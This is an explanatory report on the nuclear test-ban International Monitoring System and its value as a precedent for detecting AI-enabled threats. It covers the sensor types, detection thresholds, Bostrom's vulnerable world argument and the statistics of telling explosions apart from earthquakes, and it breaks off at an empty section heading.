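# The nuclear test-ban monitoring network as a precedent for detecting AI-enabled threats

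## The monitoring network and the argument made from it

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Its instruments record ground motion, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. None of them observes individual people, so the network interests people outside nuclear arms control who want to detect other dangerous activities without putting whole populations under surveillance. Some of those activities involve artificial intelligence (AI): a state or company might train AI models in an undeclared data centre, someone might engineer a pathogen with an AI system's help, or AI systems might carry out an attack that exists only as software. How far the IMS is a precedent for detecting such activities depends first on what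 it consists of and how it works.

### The treaty and its sensors

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, including those for civil purposes such as digging a canal. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the ban covers every environment and has no lower threshold. Even a test with the energy of one tonne of TNT would therefore violate it. Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington advocacy group, said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Instruments alone cannot fully verify such a ban, because every sensor has a smallest event that it can register. Kimball, a firm supporter of the treaty, acknowledges that very small tests might escape detection.

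The CTBTO, based in Vienna, builds and runs the test-ban treaty's verification system. It is formally still a preparatory commission because the treaty is not yet in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so. CTBTO (2026) reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of July 2026, and an annual budget of about $130 million. Member states provided about $3.1 billion from 1997 to 2025, and around four-fifths of that went to verification.

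When complete, the IMS will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table compares the planned numbers, from CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, with the numbers of facilities certified by 31 December 2025, from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Facility | What it records or does | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
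| Auxiliary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles; at 40 sites, also gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Checks samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

The primary seismic stations send their data continuously, while the auxiliary ones send data on request from Vienna. The network needs only eleven hydroacoustic stations, compared with 170 seismic ones, because low-pitched sound carries very far in the sea. Six use hydrophones, or underwater microphones. According to CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026), these hang from moored lines at least 500 metres above the sea floor, near the depth at which the ocean channels sound over long distances.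 The other five use seismometers to pick up the ground motion that ocean sound causes when it strikes land.

A certified facility meets the CTBTO's technical specifications and performance criteria. At the end of 2025, 307 of the 337 facilities (91 per cent) were certified. Of the 28 uncertified stations, eight were built but awaiting certification, two were under construction, five were under contract negotiation, and 13 had not been started. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified one more station, IS54, an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica and the last that the United States had undertaken to provide. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) describes the work involved. The team shipped about eight tons of instruments and supplies via the Falkland Islands, crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat, and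 designed the station to run on solar power and batteries, using half the power of other IMS sites.

Certified stations do not always deliver all their data. In 2024 certified hydroacoustic and auxiliary seismic stations each delivered about 84 per cent of the data they should have, primary seismic stations about 88 per cent, and infrasound stations nearly 98 per cent. The worst case was HA08, a hydrophone station at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Its northern group of hydrophones stopped sending data in March 2014 after a cable fault that Haralabus, writing for the CTBTO's hydroacoustics team, placed about 190 km from shore. The group was out of service for 12 years, but the station was still counted among the eleven certified hydroacoustic stations. The CTBTO announced in *HA08 North repaired* that the 2026 repair gave the IMS full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. Stations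 on land also need constant upkeep. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support during 2025, and the CTBTO had 62 projects under way or finished that year to replace or renovate ageing equipment.

### The path of one signal

If a state fires a nuclear device at the bottom of a deep shaft, the shock waves reach seismic stations hundreds or thousands of kilometres away within minutes. A seismometer records the ground motion digitally, and a computer at the station authenticates the record so that recipients can tell whether anyone has altered it. The record then travels to Vienna over the CTBTO's closed communications network, which combines satellite, cellular, internet and land links and carries only about 36 gigabytes a day on average.

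The record goes to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software first searches the data for signals at different stations that could have come from the same event. In 2025 a technical working group of the member states approved a new program for this step, NET-VISA, which uses Bayesian statistics to estimate which set of events best explains the signals across the whole network. Human analysts then review and correct the software's list of events to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

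Member states receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours, according to CTBTO. They can also obtain the raw data, so a state with its own national data centre can repeat the analysis instead of relying on the one done in Vienna. Radioactive gas may provide further evidence later, if it seeps out of the shaft and the wind carries it past a radionuclide station. The station measures the gas, a laboratory may check the sample, and the IDC uses weather data to trace the air's path.

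The IDC reports events and leaves governments to judge whether they were nuclear tests. Once the treaty is in force, a state will also be able to request an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches the suspect area.

IMS data has uses outside arms control. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to receive it for tsunami warnings, and researchers use it to study volcanoes, whales and the climate. The network also registered all six of North Korea's declared tests, which shows that it can do its main job of detecting nuclear explosions in at least some cases.

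### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The argument that makes this network interesting to people outside arms control starts with a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom considers this luck, since nobody knew beforehand that physics would make bombs so hard to build.

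The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are highly illegal. States also have no reliable way to solve their worst coordination problems with each other. And human motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

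The paper's case for surveillance chiefly concerns technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Some other vulnerabilities arise from the incentives of a few powerful states, and the remedy for those is stronger global governance. Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere. Threats of punishment don't deter people who do not care what happens to them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which in a world of eight billion would be over 8,000 people. Halving their number through persuasion might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because so few people are needed to cause mass destruction with a sufficiently powerful technology. The remaining option is to intercept each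 attempt during its preparation.

Bostrom calls this capacity "extremely effective preventive policing" and illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what the wearer was doing, and human officers would review anything suspicious. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. One argument for building it early, or at least having it ready, is that the warning between a dangerous discovery and its first use could be only days or even hours.

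Bostrom's claim is conditional, though it can easily sound like a recommendation. He argues that a *general* ability to survive black balls of this sort would require such surveillance. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, lists the dangers of despotism and conformity, and declines to say whether the surveillance would be desirable on balance. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

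Critics have mostly focused on the drawbacks of surveillance. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed them against the benefits and concluded that, as things stand, worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that there are other solutions, without settling on one. Nielsen also asks whether surveillance could come with guarantees strong enough to protect liberty as well as safety. A system with such guarantees would still monitor people, though under different terms.

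### The reply from sensing

Another reply is that many dangerous things can be detected directly, because they shake the ground, leak gas, give off heat or carry a telltale genetic sequence. The Panopticon has to follow everyone because, in the glass-and-battery world, only conduct sets the plotter apart. Artifact-level sensing means detecting a dangerous object or activity by its physical or digital traces, without observing individual people, and the IMS is the working example.

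Similar arguments predate the current worry about AI. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a "Citizen Sensor" scheme to help find missing radioactive material, which cited the test-ban network as a related system. Berkeley Science Review's *Make science not war* (2013) reported on an article in *Science* that presented the IMS as one of many sensor networks with wider uses in public health and safety. Fischbach (2018) discussed phones with cheap built-in gamma-ray detectors and the possibility of extending the scheme to chemical and biological weapons. Fischbach thought the main hurdle to that extension was developing a portable sensor that could recognize such agents at all. These proposals are most concrete for radioactive threats, where the IMS also offers the most direct support.

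The reply does not have to refute Bostrom, who recommends several similar partial measures, including better monitoring of disease outbreaks and technology that makes covert weapons programmes easier to detect. But he cautions that such measures protect only against special cases, and perhaps only for a time. The disagreement is therefore about how many of the dangers that matter are special cases. The argument for watching everyone is much weaker if sensors can cover most of those dangers, but only slightly weaker if the IMS works only because nuclear explosions are unusual.

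According to Bostrom, the feasibility of surveillance depends on how long it takes to use the technology destructively, how observable the steps are, and whether they can be distinguished from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The same criteria apply to sensors, along with some others. Whether the IMS is a useful precedent for detecting another threat depends on seven questions.

1. How large is the signature against its background? The signature is the measurable trace that an activity leaves. The background is everything harmless that the sensor also records. Strength alone settles little, since a faint trace in a quiet place can be easier to find than a strong one amid noise.

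2. How many harmless things look alike? Suppose a sensor never misses the real thing and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand. If it records 100,000 harmless events a year and one dangerous one, it will raise about 101 alarms, and 100 of them will be false.

3. How many actors could be responsible? When only a few governments are capable of an act, even an ambiguous signal leaves a short list of suspects. When millions of people are capable of it, investigators may have a clear signal and nobody to question, and a single miss may be one too many.

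4. What does hiding cost? An evader can make the activity smaller, muffle it, move it or disguise it as something innocent. If that costs more than the activity is worth, an imperfect sensor still deters. If it is cheap, the sensor catches the careless.

5. How long is there between signal and harm? A nuclear test is hard to hide, as Sandia LabNews, the newspaper of an American weapons laboratory, put it, but finding covert work on a device before the testing stage is a separate problem. An alarm that sounds after the event can support punishment. Prevention needs one that sounds before, with enough time left for somebody to act on it.

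6. What else does the sensor reveal? Few instruments record only their target. A radiation detector inside a phone has to report where the phone is if its alarm is to be any use, and so it also reports where the owner is. Other sensors may expose trade secrets or military sites, which gives their hosts a reason to refuse them.

7. Whose cooperation is necessary? Every sensor stands on someone's land, hangs in someone's sky or runs on someone's machines. It matters a great deal whether the party under suspicion is also the party that can switch it off.

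## Theory: why a nuclear explosion can be detected across the world

A nuclear explosion releases about 4 trillion joules per kiloton of yield in a small fraction of a second. This sudden release drives a pressure wave into the surrounding rock, water or air, and fission leaves a large amount of radioactive debris. The Earth, the ocean and the atmosphere carry parts of this signal for thousands of kilometres with modest losses, so a few hundred stations can cover the planet, although the network is weaker where the signal travels poorly.

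### Waves through the Earth

Seismology matters most, because every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground. An explosion in rock pushes outwards in all directions and so mainly produces P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the wave's direction of travel. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger surface waves and S-waves. S-waves shake the rock sideways and travel at about 60 per cent of the speed of P-waves. Seismologists use these differences in wave strength to tell explosions from earthquakes.

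P-waves that pass through the deep interior lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from their source, according to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Stations outside a large country can therefore monitor the whole of it. Farther away, the Earth's core obstructs the waves but also bends them. *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network* (Gaebler and Ceranna, 2021) describes how three kinds of core-bent waves arrive almost together at around 16,000 km and can reinforce each other. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, waves that had crossed the core reached a station in Bolivia, more than 17,000 km away.

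Within about 1,600 km of an explosion, seismic waves travel through the crust and uppermost mantle. These layers vary widely from place to place and distort the signal, so analysts have to calibrate for each region, often using earthquakes whose locations they already know. But stations within this range can detect much smaller explosions than distant ones can. The National Research Council found that regional data had improved sensitivity by as much as a factor of ten in many continental areas.

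The ground is always moving slightly, and a station can detect a distant explosion only if its signal stands out from this background noise. Gaebler and Ceranna compared the noise at IMS stations between 0.8 and 2.2 hertz, the usual frequency range of P-waves from distant sources. A station on an exposed site in the Cook Islands was about 25 decibels noisier than quiet stations in Germany and Antarctica, which means the ground there moved about 18 times as much.

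Arrays make weak signals easier to distinguish from noise. An array is a group of seismometers, sometimes more than 40, spread over an area of up to several hundred square kilometres. A wave from a distant source reaches them in a predictable order, so a computer can shift each record by the right delay and add the records together. This strengthens the signal relative to the noise, which differs between sensors and partly cancels. With *N* sensors, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of roughly the square root of *N*, so an array of 25 can detect a signal about five times weaker than a single instrument could. The delays also show the direction from which the wave came.

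### Sound in the sea and the air

*A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) explains why sound can travel even farther in the deep ocean. Sound moves faster in warm water and in water under high pressure. Below the surface, the water first gets colder, which slows the sound, and then stays cold while the pressure rises, which speeds it up again. Sound is therefore slowest in a layer about a kilometre down. Because sound bends towards slower water, a wave that leaves this layer curves back into it. The wave can cross an ocean without touching the surface or the sea bed, where it would lose energy.

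One hydrophone station can therefore monitor an entire ocean basin, which is why the network has so few. The station at Juan Fernández, off Chile, has picked up sound from seismic surveys near Japan. Each hydrophone station has three sensors in a triangle, and the differences in when a sound reaches them give the direction of its source, so two stations can be enough to locate it.

The National Research Council put the detection threshold below one tonne of TNT in most of the open ocean, and often below 100 kilograms. But land blocks the channel, and the channel may not exist at all in cold polar waters. The threshold is nearer 10 tonnes in coastal waters and enclosed seas, and in the Mediterranean the IMS depends on seismic stations instead. The five coastal stations that use seismometers are less sensitive than the hydrophones because the sound weakens and changes shape as it crosses the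 shoreline. Shipping raised the background noise between 30 and 50 hertz in the north-east Pacific by 10 to 12 decibels in 40 years, a three- to fourfold rise in sound pressure.

The atmosphere carries signals less dependably. An explosion in the air produces infrasound, some of which rises into the stratosphere or higher and bends back to the ground far away. Stratospheric winds, which can reach a third of the speed of sound, help sound travelling with them return to the ground and hinder sound travelling against them. Explosions are easiest to detect around January and July, when these winds are strong and steady, but they can be located more accurately in spring and autumn, because stations in more directions then receive the signal.

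Local wind is the main source of noise at ground level. An infrasound station has between 4 and 15 microbarometers (very sensitive pressure gauges) spread over about 10 square kilometres, each at the centre of a rosette of pipes. The pipes take in air at many points, so small gusts average out, while the much longer infrasound wave raises the pressure at all of them together. Software at the International Data Centre correlates the records from the gauges to extract the signal they share. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, 20 stations recorded the sound, which travelled twice around the Earth.

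The National Research Council estimated that the network could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the air across 80 per cent of the Earth's surface with 42 stations working, and across 90 or 95 per cent with all 60. In well-covered parts of the northern hemisphere, the threshold was only tens of tonnes. These figures describe what the stations can record, but analysts could not always use all of it. The data centre had sometimes shut down its automatic infrasound processing because it produced too many false alarms.

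### Radioactive particles and gas

Ground motion and sound show that something exploded. Radioactive debris can show that the explosion was nuclear, although it may take days or weeks to reach a station.

After a test in the open air, most fission products condense and attach to airborne dust. A radionuclide station pumps at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter for up to 24 hours and then measures the radiation from the filter. The method is so sensitive that the debris would remain detectable for more than a week even if it spread through the entire atmosphere. The CTBTO calculated that a network of 79 particle stations would have, on average, about a 97 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton atmospheric test within 14 days. The chance fell to between 30 and 90 per cent in a few ocean areas near the equator.

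Rock holds back most of the particles from an underground explosion. Xenon is harder to contain because it does not react with its surroundings. Some may escape through cracks at once, and more can seep out over weeks or months as changes in air pressure draw it up. The CTBTO calculated that 39 xenon stations would have about an 88 per cent chance of detecting an underground one-kiloton test, but this assumed that a tenth of the radioactive xenon escaped promptly, which testers try to prevent. The National Research Council was more cautious, judging that xenon might be detectable off site after at least half of all underground tests near one kiloton or larger, even when experienced teams carried them out.

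Radioactive decay steadily reduces any xenon that escapes. The four forms of xenon that the IMS measures have half-lives of 11.8 days (xenon-131m), 5.25 days (xenon-133), 2.2 days (xenon-133m) and 9.17 hours (xenon-135). After two weeks in the air, about 44 per cent of the original xenon-131m is left, 16 per cent of the xenon-133, 1 per cent of the xenon-133m and practically none of the xenon-135. Since the proportions change at known rates, analysts can use them to estimate when the explosion happened. The stations can detect as little as 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or one to two radioactive decays in a cubic metre of air every three hours. Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so a detection alone does not prove a test.

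Analysts use weather data to estimate where xenon came from, because xenon stations cannot find a direction by comparing arrival times as a seismic array does. They either trace the air back from the station or calculate forwards from a suspicious seismic event to see which stations the plume should reach. The resulting location is rough, and a plume may pass between stations undetected.

### From magnitude to yield

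Seismologists express the size of an event as its body-wave magnitude (mb). They measure the P-wave at each station, correct for distance and depth, and average the results. The scale is logarithmic, so an event of mb 5 moves the ground ten times as much as one of mb 4. For a nuclear explosion in hard rock, a widely used relation is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(*Y*),

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, trace it to work by Ringdal and colleagues in 1992 on the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It should also hold for the old, stable rock that underlies much of North America and Eurasia.

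For a yield of 0.5 kilotons, the logarithm is −0.30, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.23, or about 4.2. The calculation also works in reverse. For an explosion of mb 6.1, the logarithm of the yield is (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, so the yield is about 160 kilotons. Both yields are within the range for which Khalturin and colleagues had Semipalatinsk data, 230 tonnes to 165 kilotons, although the second is close to the upper limit.

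The constants depend on local conditions. P-waves from the Nevada test site travel less efficiently, so the National Research Council uses 4.05 instead of 4.45 there, which raises the estimated yield for an mb of 6.1 from 160 to about 540 kilotons. The factor of 0.75 partly reflects testers' practice of burying larger devices deeper to contain them. For explosions of different sizes at the same depth, the factor is 1.0. The National Research Council also uses 1.0 for all events below mb 4, because it doubts that anyone would bury a very small test as shallowly as the other formula implies. This change makes little difference at 0.5 kilotons, but at mb 3.8 it raises the estimated yield from about 140 to 220 tonnes. All these formulas assume that the device sits tightly in the rock, since a large cavity around it would muffle the signal.

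### The smallest explosion the network can detect

A detection threshold is the magnitude of the smallest event that a network has a stated probability of detecting, usually 90 per cent, at enough stations to locate it, usually three. Gaebler and Ceranna calculated it from station noise. At each station they took the average noise *V*, required a signal *S* times as strong (they set *S* at 3), and divided by the square root of the number of sensors *N*:

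*D* = *SV* / √*N*.

*D* is the weakest signal that a station can pick out. The formula mb = log10(*D*/*T*) + *C* converts it into a magnitude, where *T* is the period of the wave and *C* corrects for distance. This magnitude was calculated for every station and each of 259,200 cells on a map of the globe. The threshold for each cell was the third-lowest station result, because three stations have to register the event. One excellent station beside a test site therefore does not lower the threshold much unless two others are also well placed.

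Using only the primary seismic stations and the coastal hydroacoustic ones, Gaebler and Ceranna found an average detection threshold of mb 4.0 worldwide. It was 3.9 in the northern hemisphere, where most of the stations are, and 4.2 in the southern. The threshold reached 4.6 around Antarctica and the South Atlantic, but much of that area is ocean, where the hydrophones are far more sensitive. Removing half of the primary stations raised the average threshold by only about 0.2, which suggests that the network can lose many stations without becoming much weaker. However, they chose the stations at random, whereas a state hiding a test would be more likely to cut off the ones nearest its test site.

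Thresholds also change over time. Gaebler and Ceranna found no daily or seasonal pattern in the global figure for 2013, although Kværna (2019), in *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability*, lists seasonal noise as one factor affecting it. Large earthquakes have a larger effect. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, reported in *Threshold Magnitudes* (1997) that nine minutes after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Pakistan, the threshold for the network of the time had risen above mb 4.5 almost everywhere and above 5.0 in parts of Asia and Africa. By the Semipalatinsk formula, mb 5.0 corresponds to more than five kilotons.

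Analysts can still estimate the maximum size of an explosion hidden in such an interval. If a station records nothing when a signal should have arrived, any hidden explosion must have been too weak to exceed the noise there. Magnitudes measured at single stations scatter by about 0.4 around the true value, so if the noise at one station is equivalent to an event of mb 4.0, analysts can be 90 per cent confident that a hidden event was below 4.52. A second station with the same noise lowers the limit to 4.20. Using the whole network, NORSAR could conclude that no hidden event after the Pakistan earthquake had been much above mb 4, even in the worst-affected areas.

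Other researchers have estimated the normal threshold in different ways. The National Research Council used a map by the Norwegian seismologists Kværna and Ringdal, which drew heavily on operating experience with the 38 primary stations sending data in late 2007. In 2013 Kværna and Ringdal published a slightly lower threshold, mb 3.7 or below everywhere and as low as 3.0 in parts of Europe, Central Asia and North America. *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability* (Pennington and Price, 2025) compared the events each station reported with a fuller earthquake catalogue to see what the station had missed. The table gives the results as yields, converted with the National Research Council's formulas for small explosions.

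| Estimate | Area | Threshold (mb) | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where they travel poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tonnes | 560 tonnes |
| National Research Council | Asia, Europe, North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | 220 tonnes |
| Kværna and Ringdal | Whole world | 3.7 | 180 tonnes | 450 tonnes |
| Gaebler and Ceranna | World average | 4.0 | 350 tonnes | 890 tonnes |
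| Pennington and Price | Most of the world | 4.0 | 350 tonnes | 890 tonnes |

The two higher estimates are probably too cautious. Gaebler and Ceranna left out the higher frequencies at which many stations record weak signals more clearly, and modelled an earthquake-like source. Modelling an explosion instead would lower their threshold by 0.2. Pennington and Price relied on published catalogues, from which analysts often omit signals that the stations recorded.

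The network's designers aimed to detect tests of about one kiloton, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). In a February 2026 statement, CTBTO (2026) put the current capability at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. This is close to the National Research Council's worldwide figure for regions where waves travel poorly, so CTBTO seems willing to vouch for it everywhere. In many places the IMS records much smaller events, but recording an event is easier than identifying it. Later that month CTBTO described 500 tonnes as the level from which it can identify events "consistent with nuclear test explosions".

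Detecting much smaller explosions would be difficult with the same design. Koper (2019), a seismologist, argued that detecting explosions of 0.1 to 100 tonnes would require data from thousands of seismometers outside the IMS. The United States already combines its own stations with others near the countries it is concerned about, and the National Research Council put the resulting detection threshold at about 20 tonnes. Lowering the threshold also picks up more harmless events. About 21 seismic events a day exceed mb 4.0, and about 210 exceed mb 3.0.

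### Why a distinctive signature is not enough

Antineutrinos would in principle be better evidence of a nuclear explosion than anything the IMS records. These particles have no charge and almost no mass, and the fragments of split atoms emit them while decaying. A one-kiloton fission explosion produces about 10²⁴ of them, nearly a third within ten seconds. No practical amount of rock can stop them, so a tester could not contain them as he might contain xenon. Earthquakes and chemical explosions don't produce such a burst.

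Physicists have considered detecting antineutrinos from nuclear explosions since at least 1951. The group that first detected antineutrinos initially considered using a bomb test as the source, but even a few hundred metres from a one-kiloton explosion, their detector would have registered only a few particles. They used a nuclear reactor instead. According to *Colloquium* (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2020), nobody is known to have detected antineutrinos from a nuclear explosion since.

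Antineutrinos can pass through a mountain, so nearly all of them also pass through a detector. The usual detector is a huge tank of water, deep underground to shield it from cosmic rays. Very occasionally, an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus in the water and produces a flash of light. *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Foxe, Bowyer and colleagues, 2020) assumes that five such events in a short burst would be convincing. It calculates that a detector would need about 200 million tonnes of water to record five events from a one-kiloton explosion 1,000 km away. Hyper-Kamiokande, a very large detector planned in Japan, would hold 260,000 tonnes and cost an estimated $1 billion. The paper estimates that the larger detector would cost about $400 billion, and a worldwide network of 100 would cost $40 trillion.

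A seismic signal can make antineutrinos from an explosion easier to detect by showing when to look. Carr, Dalnoki-Veress and Bernstein (2018), in *Sensitivity of seismically cued antineutrino detectors to nuclear explosions*, calculated how large a detector must be to confirm that a suspicious seismic event involved fission. Even with a seismic cue, a detector the size of Hyper-Kamiokande could confirm a 25-kiloton explosion from no more than about 100 km away, according to the *Applied Antineutrino Physics 2018 Proceedings* (2019). An explosion that large would already have produced a strong seismic signal.

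Xenon is a less certain sign of a test than antineutrinos, because it may not escape and has other sources, but a xenon station costs about $1 million. Foxe and colleagues compared the two methods for a detector 50 km from an explosion at a known test site. An antineutrino detector would need 500,000 tonnes of water to detect a one-kiloton explosion. A xenon detector could detect an explosion equivalent to about 1.5 kilograms of TNT, even if only a thousandth of the xenon leaked out. The antineutrino detector would do better only if a test leaked almost no gas, and Foxe and colleagues concluded that the slight benefit of covering that case could not justify the cost.

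## Statistical studies: how an explosion is told apart from harmless events

Many earthquakes and mining blasts resemble a nuclear explosion until somebody analyses the seismic signals. Few actors could carry out a nuclear test, though, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce. That scarcity does not depend on the sensors, so anyone copying the IMS for another threat can try to develop similar analysis but cannot count on a short list of suspects.

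### Finding the events

The IDC listed 34,849 events in its reviewed bulletin for 2024. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* (Villagrán, Mialle and Graham) puts the usual total since 2009 at 34,000 to 39,000 a year. In 2011, the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan and its aftershocks raised the total to almost 45,000. *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* (Graham and Le Bras) counts 666,465 events from 2000 to 2020. Six of them, or about one in 111,000, were nuclear tests, all by North Korea.

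Before analysts can ask what caused an event, software has to assemble it from signals at different stations, and it often makes mistakes. Graham and Le Bras report that analysts rejected about half of the events on the last automatic list, which is ready six hours after the data arrive, and added others the software had missed. These errors also affect identification, since a signal from the wrong source distorts an event's estimated location, depth and magnitude.

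NET-VISA, the Bayesian program that member states approved in 2025, is meant to assemble events more reliably than the older program, which searched a grid of points covering the globe for combinations of signals that could share an origin. NET-VISA treats each signal as a possible P-wave and proposes events that could have produced it. It then repeatedly adjusts the events and reassigns the signals until it finds the most probable explanation of the whole set. It also accounts for the chances that a station misses a real signal or reports a false one, and estimates those chances from bulletins that analysts have already corrected.

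*The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019) compared the two programs on 292 events from 2013 that seismologists had confirmed independently. NET-VISA found 135, the older program 99 and the IDC's analysts 126. All three missed 144 of the events, probably because many were too small for such a sparse network to detect. NET-VISA missed about 19 per cent fewer events than the older program (157 against 193), much less than the 60 per cent reduction reported in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017). NET-VISA's locations were off by 98 km on average, compared with 81 km for the older program and 21 km for the analysts, so human review is still essential.

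A program that learns from past bulletins learns mostly about earthquakes. Tomuta, who headed the IDC's software applications section, lists this as a risk in *Trustworthy AI Systems*. NET-VISA might, for example, reject an event in a place with no history of earthquakes. To prevent this, the model gives every location on Earth some probability of an event. North Korea's 2013 test lost 12.7 points for its location but still scored 821.5 in total. A very small test that only three or four stations recorded would score far less, so the same penalty would matter more.

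NET-VISA originally retrained itself every week on recent data, and some experts feared that a bad week of data could disrupt operations. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues describe a version that learns from about ten years of data instead. In a test on eight weeks of data, it matched 78 per cent of the events in the analysts' bulletin, up from 77 per cent. The researchers count a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one when comparing versions. Analysts then have more false events to delete, but they may never learn of an event the software missed.

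### Ruling out natural causes

Once analysts have corrected the list, software applies several tests to each event. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the main ones.

The simplest test is depth, since nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres underground. Analysts can estimate depth from an echo, the part of the P-wave that travels up from the event, reflects off the surface and follows the direct wave to the station. A longer delay between the two means a deeper event. Noise often hides the echo of a small event, and the estimated depth may then be uncertain by many kilometres. The test also cannot distinguish a shallow earthquake from an explosion.

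A second test compares mb with surface-wave magnitude (Ms), which is usually higher for an earthquake than for an explosion of the same mb. But small events produce weak surface waves, and waves from a larger earthquake elsewhere can easily mask them.

Seismologists can also compare P-waves with S-waves. At a station in South Korea, North Korea's 2006 test produced large P-waves and much smaller S-waves, while a 2002 earthquake in the same region produced small P-waves and much larger S-waves. For small events, this comparison relies on high-frequency waves, which fade quickly with distance, so it needs nearby stations and careful calibration. It is still valuable because the overall shape of a signal can mislead. Waves from the same place follow much the same path, whatever caused them, so signals from an explosion and an aftershock can look similar. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground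 explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) reports that software searching for signals resembling North Korean explosions also picked up all five of the small aftershocks under study.

In the ocean, the type of sound can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Earthquakes shake the sea bed and send a signal called a T-phase into the water, while an explosion in the water produces a sharper signal called an H-phase. Underwater volcanoes can also produce H-phases.

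Mining blasts are harder to exclude because they are explosions near the surface. Mines usually fire rows of charges a fraction of a second apart, which can leave a regular pattern in the signal's frequencies. The blasts also tend to recur at known pits, often at regular hours. Many produce detectable infrasound. Graham and Le Bras found that most events recorded by both seismic and infrasound stations were below mb 3.5, and that the majority came from mining sites. Small blasts are the hardest to recognise, because distant stations may not record enough of the signal to show the frequency pattern, and a single charge doesn't produce one.

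The table shows what the automatic tests achieved in 2024, with the number of events calculated from the percentages that Villagrán and colleagues give.

| Result | Share of events | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared as natural or otherwise non-nuclear | 29.9% | 10,400 |
| Below mb 3.5, so not tested | 37.7% | 13,100 |
| Too little data for any test | 18.0% | 6,300 |
| Tested but not cleared | 14.4% | 5,000 |

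The software therefore cleared fewer than a third of the events. Most of the others were probably harmless, but someone had to decide that by other means. The automatic tests skip events below mb 3.5, which corresponds to an explosion of roughly 110 to 280 tonnes, depending on how well the rock carries the waves. From 2012 to 2024 they cleared about 95 per cent of events above mb 6, but only about 45 per cent of those between mb 3.5 and 4, where another 38 per cent had too little data.

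The software is designed to be cautious about clearing events. A positive result on any one test removes an event from the list, so each additional test creates another chance of removing a real explosion. Villagrán and colleagues explain that a working group of member states therefore decided against using the ratio of P-waves to S-waves in automatic screening. The IDC still calculates the ratio, and national experts can use it when they study a particular event.

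### How a test can clear a real explosion

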